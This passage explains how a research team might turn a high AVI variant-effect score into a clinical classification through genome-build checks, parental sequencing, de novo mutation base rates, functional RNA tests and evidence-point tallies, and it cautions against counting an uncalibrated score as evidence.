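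Researchers have done this for older programs. ClinGen, an American project that refines the guidelines, recommends treating a SpliceAI score of 0.2 or more as supporting evidence that a variant disrupts splicing. Other researchers have calibrated AlphaMissense, but its thresholds don't apply to AVI, which combines AlphaMissense's score with 17 other inputs.

Calibrating AVI would be harder because each class of variant would need its own thresholds, and geneticists know of few enhancer variants that definitely cause disease. The circularity in ClinVar's classifications could also make AVI look more reliable than it is. A laboratory that used AVI would have to stop counting AlphaMissense and conservation separately, since AVI already includes both.

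### From a high score to a classification

Suppose a research team is studying a child with a severe disease and two healthy parents. One of the child's variants, deep inside an intron, has an AVI of 32, and most of the score comes from splicing.

The team should first check that it has looked up the right variant, because the Atlas uses the GRCh38 version of the reference genome and many older records use a different one. If the team also runs AlphaGenome 2, it should check whether the predicted measurement was in the training data. The model labels each track as "observed" or as one of two kinds of imputed track, and Google DeepMind advises treating the "exploratory" kind only as a hypothesis.

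Next, the team considers whether the gene fits the child's symptoms, and sequences the parents' DNA. If a healthy parent has the same variant, it is unlikely to cause a severe dominant disease, however high its score. For a recessive disease, the team looks for a harmful variant in each of the child's two copies of the gene, normally one inherited from each parent.

If neither parent has the variant, it is probably a new mutation. The mutation rate is about 1.2 per 100 million letters, so a child has about 70 new single-letter mutations across the 6 billion letters in both copies of the genome. If these were a random sample of all possible SNVs, about half of all children would have at least one new mutation with an AVI of 20 or more, and 7% would have at least one with an AVI of 30 or more. Most of those children are healthy, so even a new mutation with a high score needs further evidence.

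The team then tests the predicted mechanism. For a splicing variant, it looks for abnormal RNA in the patient's cells, preferably from a tissue that uses the gene. Blood may not give a clear answer, as in the *DNM1* case, so the team could instead put the variant into suitable cells in the laboratory. For an enhancer variant, it would edit the enhancer and measure the gene's RNA. ClinGen recommends checking such an experiment on at least 11 variants with known effects before its results count as moderate evidence.

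If the tests support the prediction, the evidence might be:

| Evidence | Strength | Points |
|---|---|---|
| New mutation, with both parents' identities confirmed | Strong | 4 |
| Absent from population databases | Supporting | 1 |
| Abnormal splicing in a well-checked experiment | Moderate | 2 |

The total is 7 points, which corresponds to a probability of about 95% that the variant is pathogenic, so it is classified as "likely pathogenic". A clinical laboratory would still have to confirm the variant with its own validated test before doctors used the result.

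Without the experiment, the total would be 5 points, or 81%, and the variant would remain of uncertain significance. One extra point for the AVI score would make it "likely pathogenic", even though nobody had measured the variant's effect. Awarding that point would not be justified if the score had not been calibrated.
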